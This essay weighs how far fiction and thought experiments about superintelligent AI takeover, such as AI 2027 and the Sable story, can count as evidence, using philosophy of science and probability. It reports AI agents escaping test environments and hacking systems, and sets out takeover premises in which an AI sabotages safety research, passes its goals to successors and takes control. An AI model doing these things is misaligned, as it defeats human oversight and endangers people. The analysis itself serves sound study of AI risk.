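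That expectation was about timing, but it matters more for the thought experiments that the designers had not deliberately included a way in, so the models had to find attack paths nobody had planned. The conditions did help them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Because both models succeeded every time, the test can't measure how much more they can do.

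In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December.

The designers of Zero Energy knew that an attacker would look for weaknesses in software, since the test was built to measure that, but they did not know which weaknesses the models would find. Sauer likewise knew the trick but not where it would work. The Aztecs, by contrast, had no idea that a weapon like the gun was possible. The surprises in mathematics and security so far are mostly new uses of known kinds of method. They support the claim that people can't predict a more able system's particular moves, but not the stronger claim that it would use means of a kind nobody had thought of.

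### When AI did less than people expected

Early AI researchers often overestimated how fast the field would progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, though he allowed that it might take until 2030.

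These predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates. But like the forecasts in the 2022 tournament, they were wrong about timing, so they are no better as evidence against the thought experiments than the tournament is as evidence for them. Computers have since done both things Simon and Newell predicted, and they now play chess much better than they would need to in order to win a world title.

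People have also overestimated what existing AI systems had done. Binder recalls that in October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten of Paul Erdős's problems, which other people had already solved in little-known papers. *AI forecasting in 2026* similarly criticizes research papers in which AI beats superforecasters, because the models answered questions whose outcomes were already known, and information about the outcomes can leak into such tests. In live competitions on Metaculus, professional forecasters' lead over AI programs more than doubled between late 2024 and mid-2025, then almost vanished in 2026.

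Other failures concern what AI can do outside a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and newer models may help more. Still, the result casts some doubt on stories in which an AI sends instructions to whoever will follow them, because good advice may not be enough for someone who has never done laboratory work.

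Even in games, AI's ability remains uneven. Chen reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the best models win this strategy card game more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting, but at most 20% of the time at its hardest. The best models available only months earlier could barely win at all.

#### The race for high-ranking curves

One of AI's successes in mathematics also shows a limit. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

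$$y^2 = x^3 - 2$$

One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The straight line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating steps like this produces infinitely many solutions. On some curves, one starting solution isn't enough to generate the rest. The rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed, and the curve above has rank 1. Almost all elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

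Mathematicians had taken 18 years to raise the record rank of an elliptic curve from 28 to 29. In August 2026 Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Beating the record took it days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. In October the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li reached a rank of at least 32, according to theHigherGeometer (2026).

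In November Quanta Magazine reported on the contest under the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". AI-assisted searches had taken the record from 29 to 32. AI made the search far faster, but it relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and the question mathematicians most want to answer, whether ranks have a limit, is still open.

### Whether the famous surprises are a biased sample

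Advances in AI that experts thought were years away are easier to notice than promised advances that never came, because the unexpected advances happen on a particular day and newspapers report them. If people overestimated and underestimated AI equally often, but nine in ten underestimates became well known and only one in ten overestimates did, a reader would hear of nine underestimates for every overestimate and conclude that experts are always too cautious.

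Counting the failures too helps to correct for this. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems it gave its model, so the model produced something worth releasing about 9% of the time. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had implied a rate of 45%. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 230 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Three proofs had been withdrawn by 10 October and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics. A 6% success rate on open problems is still extraordinary, but someone who saw only the 372 papers might have guessed a much higher rate.

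The choice of problems can also mislead observers. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* observed that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from questions posed by one mathematician, Paul Erdős, and asked what made them unusual. It was reasonable then to suspect that AI was particularly well suited to his problems. That explanation is much weaker now because the October results covered most broad areas of mathematics.

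In mathematics, Binder's list is the best answer to the charge of bias. It ranks problems by how often papers mention them, regardless of whether AI has solved them, so it includes the 68 that are still open as well as the 32 that are not. The tournament questions are also fairly safe from this bias because the organisers fixed them in 2022. But most were about scores and dates, so we can't use them to judge whether people underestimate how far AI will go.

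Not everyone was surprised, either. Epoch AI wrote in the introduction to *FrontierMath*, its collection of open problems, that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems written to test AI's value to researchers. Observers who noticed that the model had solved most of the problems had less reason to be surprised in October than those who took the grade in the headline as a sign of weakness.

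There is no comparable record of how often AI's methods have surprised observers. Tournament forecasters predict when AI will reach a score, but hardly ever how it will do so, so the known examples are the ones somebody thought worth describing. Methods that experts would have guessed go unreported, and there may be many more of them. The AI Security Institute could start to correct this by asking security experts, before each test, to list the ways they would try to break in, and then counting how often a model succeeds in a way nobody listed.

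## What a story can and cannot show

Tests of existing AI provide little evidence about minds far above the human level, so writers who want to describe such a mind have to invent it. Philosophers disagree about what we can learn from an invented case. John Norton, a philosopher of science, gives the most sceptical answer in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*. He thinks that a thought experiment is an argument in the form of a story, so it can teach us about the world only through its premises. To check one, we should write out its premises, including the unstated ones, and judge them as we would the premises of any other argument.

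Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, does this with a puzzle about relativity. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of the same size, and sends the rod towards the slot at an angle and at enormous speed. According to relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction they travel. Measured from the plate, the rod shrinks and passes through the slot. But measured from the rod, the plate is moving, so the slot shrinks and the rod seems too long to fit. Relativity seems to contradict itself here only because the story assumes that the rod and the slot are parallel in both cases. Measured from the rod, the slot is tilted, and the rod gets through.

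Some philosophers think thought experiments can do more than arguments. James Brown believes a few of them let us perceive laws of nature directly. Norton answers that the thought experiment about the rod and the slot would have felt like such a perception, even though it was wrong. Tamar Gendler thinks thought experiments can show us where our concepts need revising. Norton agrees, but he thinks ordinary arguments can do this too.

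The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such stories "intuition pumps". *Intuition Pumps* (Dennett, 1996) says that he first used the term to criticize John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Dennett thinks intuition pumps are useful if people use them correctly, but he says they lead the audience to a feeling of insight rather than a conclusion. In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he recommends a test he got from Hofstadter, which is to vary every detail of the story and see whether the intuition survives. If a story works only because the audience isn't thinking clearly about some detail, Dennett calls it a "boom crutch", because it explodes in the user's face.

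One of Frost's readers changed an assumption in *That Alien Message*. The story's slow-witted beings have never dealt with a simulated world, whereas AI developers will have dealt with many weaker systems before they meet a superintelligence. So the reader imagined that an earlier simulated world had already attacked the beings, and that their first message to this one was a threat to delete it if anybody tried the same thing. Escape feels much less certain in that version.

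### A takeover story as a list of premises

Barnett and colleagues complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is hard to reply to because one of its three parts is a story and nearly every chapter in the other two opens with a parable. Norton's method deals well with this problem and works on any takeover story.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known stories of this kind. Lifland summarises the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A company called OpenBrain builds AI that can do nearly all of its programming by early 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later. Employees notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks a memo about it. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and by 2030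 the AIs control almost everything and kill almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, and its next AIs turn out to have the same goals as people.

Without its names, dates and plot twists, the first ending makes five claims:

1. AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.
2. Its goals come to differ from those its developers intended.
3. People see warning signs but carry on, because a rival is close behind.
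4. The AI succeeds in giving its own goals to its successors.
5. Companies and governments hand over so much control that they can't take it back.

The list shows what a reader has to believe, but the plot is not evidence for any of these claims. The reasons for them are in the scenario's separate supplements. The fourth claim is easy to overlook in the story. It requires AI to work out how to build a new AI that has the intended goals, which its developers failed to do. This is plausible if the AI is a far better researcher than they are, but someone who thinks the problem is nearly impossible would need a reason to expect that the AI could solve it.

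The third claim depends on how close the rival is. In the story, China is only months behind because it stole OpenBrain's model. If China were three years behind, the committee would have time for a long pause, and a vote to carry on would be much less likely. The writers tried to end the story with a pause of more than two or three months, but Lifland says they couldn't make the politics realistic. Their failure suggests that such a pause would be hard to arrange, but the evidence is weak because people often fail to imagine things that later happen, as some gatekeepers in the AI-box experiment found.

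### What the authors claim for their stories

People tell stories about superintelligence for at least four purposes, and a story that is good for one may be useless for another.

| Purpose | What the story has to get right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| To show that something is possible | Every step could happen, and the steps fit together | One step that can't happen |
| To illustrate a mechanism | How one thing causes another | Evidence that the cause rarely has that effect |
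| To loosen a failure of imagination | It describes something the reader had wrongly ignored | Good reasons for having ignored it |
| To forecast | How likely the events are | Different events |

A story alone usually can't show even that something is possible. A novelist can describe a perpetual motion machine without noticing that it couldn't work. Cegłowski opens his talk on Idle Words with the example of the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Before the test, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Imagining the disaster raised a good question, but the physicists needed a calculation to answer it. They could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions well. Nobody can do a similar calculation to show that superintelligence would be dangerous or that it would be safe.

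*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses its story of the AI Sable mainly to illustrate a mechanism. In the book's online supplement, under *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the story "isn't a prediction" and that any particular path is very unlikely. Under *Why did you pick this setup?*, they add that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They set the story in the near future because that is easier to write. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would make a story less believable, just as an accurate account of social media and obesity would have baffled most people in 1925. But they do forecast the ending, because they think almost every path leads to it.

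*It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (2022) is a short story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. According to its introduction, it may help to stretch the reader's imagination. The story uses only kinds of AI that researchers already knew about in 2022, and links to papers on them. This makes it a good answer to anyone who says they can't imagine how current methods could lead to disaster, but it doesn't show how likely such a disaster is.

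*AI 2027* is a qualified forecast. The summary on its website calls it "our best guess". Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to say what was most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AI's goals would go wrong, but had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. For example, they thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would end up with the specific goals it has in the story.

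The year in the title of *AI 2027* was also earlier than its authors' median estimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander says that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median to 2028 before publication but still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The others expected it to take longer. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and 49% later or never. Then 2027 is the most likely year, even though there is an 85% chance that superintelligence won't arrive that year and the median is 2030. Alexander suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning he would expect events to move more slowly about four times out of five.

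Choosing the likeliest event at every point has another odd effect, which Lifland describes. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary, such as a war or a sudden scientific breakthrough. The likeliest story of any single month leaves it out, so a story that is five years long will contain nothing extraordinary at all. But the chance of at least one such event in 60 months is

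$$1 - 0.97^{60} \approx 0.84$$

Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* should probably have included more wild events, although critics would then have pointed out how unlikely each one was.

People can check a story against events if its authors offer it as a forecast. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, noted in 2026 that, by the authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as they had predicted for that point. The leading AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level. Nobody can check the story of Sable this way, because its authors never claimed its events would happen.

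### Why detail is convincing

Suppose that each of the five claims in the *AI 2027* story has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Someone who finds each of the story's five steps very plausible should still think the whole story probably won't happen. Adding a sixth step could only make it less likely, but readers often find a story more believable when it has more detail.

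Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* by describing a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most (85%) chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

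The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman asked another group about a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In that group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake in a similar test.

The same researchers also tested forecasts. They asked some people how likely an outcome was in the following year, and asked others how likely the same outcome was together with a possible cause. Students judged one outcome, a flood, and 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, judged the other two.

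| Outcome | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union break off relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The professionals rated an invasion followed by a diplomatic break as more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. If adding one cause can raise an estimate that much, a book chapter full of them might raise it much more.

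Nobody in the experiment saw both versions of a question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Some of the people who saw only the outcome may not have thought of Poland, and their estimates may have been too low. If so, a story can improve a reader's judgement by reminding them of something they had overlooked. The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong on average, but not which one, so it doesn't follow that we should always lower our estimates after reading a story.

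Tversky and Kahneman also found that when people judge probabilities by imagining scenarios, they overrate outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan. They underrate outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of that plan. Both sides of the argument about AI can use this finding, because a takeover and an effort to keep a superintelligence under control are both plans with many steps, and readers will probably overrate the chance that either would succeed.

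#### Many routes to one ending

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many other stories have the same ending. They sketch three other beginnings under *Why did you pick this setup?* AI might suddenly get much better at learning from little data. Progress might stall for a decade until somebody finds a better method. Or AI might slowly spread through the economy, without any breakthrough, until it could do without people.

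This is a good reply, but the routes have some steps in common. Suppose that every route needs the same two steps, each with an 80% chance, and that there are then three independent ways to finish, each of which needs three more steps at 80%. One way of finishing has a chance of 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 0.512, so the chance of reaching the ending is

$$0.8^2 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.512)^3\right) \approx 0.57$$

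This is much higher than the 33% for a single story. But it can never rise above 64%, however many ways of finishing anyone thinks of, because that is the chance that both shared steps happen. Every route Yudkowsky and Soares describe needs an AI that can defeat humanity and has goals that conflict with people's survival. More stories won't persuade critics who doubt either of these.

#### When multiplying misleads

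Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give an answer that is far too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2%, yet he won. One unlikely success doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but this forecast had an obvious weakness. A candidate who has survived the first three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50%.

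The number of steps also depends on who is counting. If somebody split each of the five steps in the *AI 2027* story into four smaller ones and gave each of these an 80% chance as well, the story's probability would fall from 33% to about 1%, although nothing about the future had changed. To keep the probability at 33%, each smaller step would need a chance of about 95%. People are often reluctant to give figures that high, so a long list of steps can make almost any story look impossible.

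### Whether stories change readers' estimates

People who write takeover stories hope to make the danger feel more real, and some say so. Lifland told AXRP that people are also more likely to finish a story than an abstract argument. He credits much of *AI 2027*'s success to Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Engaging prose doesn't make a forecast more likely to come true, so it would be useful to know how much it affects what readers believe.

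Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to expect the result they had imagined. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of headlines about AI in three survey experiments with over 10,000 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made people more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms.

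Stories differ from headlines, however, and are not always the most persuasive format. In the 2025 persuasion trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts worked better than storytelling. A better test for *AI 2027* would give some readers the full scenario and others only the list of claims, then ask both groups for a probability. If the first group gave a higher one, the difference would come from the storytelling, since both groups would have read the same claims.

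### The author decides who is foolish

A story can't show that people would fail to stop an AI, because the author chooses what mistakes they make. Critics say that nobody in the story of Sable suspects an AI when they should, and readers of *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* called Mr. Humman a caricature.

This also limits what we can learn by changing a story's details. We can adjust a real device and observe the result, but whoever changes a story also decides what happens next. For example, AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a 40-minute video simplified the book's plot and made Sable more like existing AI systems.

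Letting other people make the decisions is a partial solution. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, a kind of role-play, with hundreds of participants. If somebody else plays the president, the author can't simply make the president ignore a warning. But the organisers still choose the starting point and the rules, and people who agree to role-play an AI crisis for a day may not behave like people in a real one.

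Yudkowsky and Soares instead invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align (to give the goals its developers intend) or unrealistically powerless. The challenge is fair, because optimists who take it up have to say which mistakes people would avoid and how. But optimists who can't write such a story may only lack imagination, and Yudkowsky has argued that being unable to imagine something is a poor reason to think it won't happen.

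### Treating fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky himself gave one of the best-known warnings about stories. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the website Read the Sequences, he complained that people responded to any mention of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treated the films as historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, even though they didn't believe the films were true.

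Yudkowsky's main objection is that stories can't express uncertainty. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft with a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20% a crowbar and 45% a black discus. A real author has to give the hero one weapon, even if a forecaster would have no idea which. Authors also choose events that are exciting. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

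A vivid story also draws attention to one possibility out of a huge number. Yudkowsky compares *The Matrix* to a claim that needs 100 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds in its favour. Such a claim starts with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence, its probability is about one in five, and it is worth discussing. Somebody who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped those 98 bits, which are nearly all the evidence the claim needs.

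The warning applies to Sable as much as to the Terminator. Yudkowsky can consistently tell Sable's story as an illustration, since he doesn't ask readers to treat it as evidence. But readers may do so anyway, and he explained in 2007 why they find it hard not to. He had made the same mistake himself when somebody cited a character from a Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a person who didn't exist.

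### An idea that appeals to clever people

In his 2016 talk, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", Cegłowski listed six premises behind Bostrom's argument, including that computers can become much faster and that an AI would want to improve itself. He gave reasons to doubt some of them, but also argued that people should be wary of the idea even if they can't find a mistake in it. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended the talk.

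Cegłowski asks us to imagine that people in strange robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of talking to them, we can't fault their argument. On the "inside view", which considers only the argument, we should join them. On the "outside view", which considers what sort of people hold such beliefs and how they behave, we should close the door. He thinks belief in superintelligence looks like a religion from the outside, with a godlike being, a promise of immortality, an approaching end of the world and a need for donations. He admits that he is easily persuaded. As a young man, he listened to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home at night, and sometimes had to pull over because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him.

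Cegłowski took part of this argument from Scott Alexander, who had noticed that he found one crackpot history after another convincing, even though they contradicted each other. Alexander concluded that he shouldn't trust his own judgement of such arguments, but he later helped write *AI 2027*.

The outside view is useful when we can't judge an argument for ourselves, but the conclusion depends on which comparison we choose. People who warn about AI resemble a cult in some ways, but they also resemble the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, who were wrong but not foolish. Cegłowski's other complaint, that the subject can't be studied by experiment, has become less true since 2016 because researchers can now measure how well AI systems persuade people and break into computers, though they still can't experiment on superintelligence itself.

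Someone who is easily persuaded should also distrust clever reassurance. Cegłowski's talk is funny, vivid and full of stories, but none of that makes it more likely to be correct.

### Reassuring stories

Norton points out that people can often answer a thought experiment with another that leads to the opposite result. Suppose an engineer doubles the width of a helicopter's rotor and halves its speed. The rotor now pushes down twice as much air each second, at half the speed, so the lift stays the same. Repeated forever, this would give an infinitely wide rotor that doesn't turn but still lifts the helicopter. Now suppose the engineer starts with a rotor that isn't turning and doubles its width forever. This rotor never produces any lift. Both stories assume that whatever stays true through every doubling is still true at infinity, and since they contradict each other, that assumption can't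 be safe.

Comparisons with animals can also support opposite conclusions. To show that intelligence doesn't guarantee victory, Cegłowski recalls that in the 1930s Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus, and the emus scattered and survived. But American hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon, which had once numbered in the billions. People were far more intelligent than either bird, so the gap in intelligence can't explain why only the pigeon died out. The difference was probably the size of the effort. The army sent only a few men with two guns, whereas pigeon hunters killed for profit over decades. When the Australian authorities offered a bounty in 1934, hunters killed more than 57,000 emus in six months.

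A reader of The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's comparisons with horses, whose numbers people largely control. The reader wrote that people want to eradicate the mosquito that carries malaria but are nowhere near doing so. Another reader answered that intelligence decides the outcome only when the gap is large. This doesn't explain why mosquitoes survive, since the gap between them and people is enormous. They survive because they are tiny, numerous and quick to breed. People are large, few and slow to breed by comparison, but they can understand a threat and organise against it, which no other animal can. So neither horses nor mosquitoes are a good guide to how people would do against a superintelligence.

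Readers can pick apart happy endings as easily as disasters. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the company has only a few months to make its AI safe and can't be sure that it has succeeded. Lifland agreed with his interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in that ending.

Short reassurances are harder to criticise because they contain little detail. "We'd just unplug it" leaves four assumptions unstated: people would notice the danger in time, they would agree to act, the AI would be running only on machines they could reach, and they could manage without it. If each assumption has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. That isn't the overall chance of keeping control, because people might also stop an AI in other ways. Similarly, the 33% for the *AI 2027* story isn't the overall chance of losing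 control.
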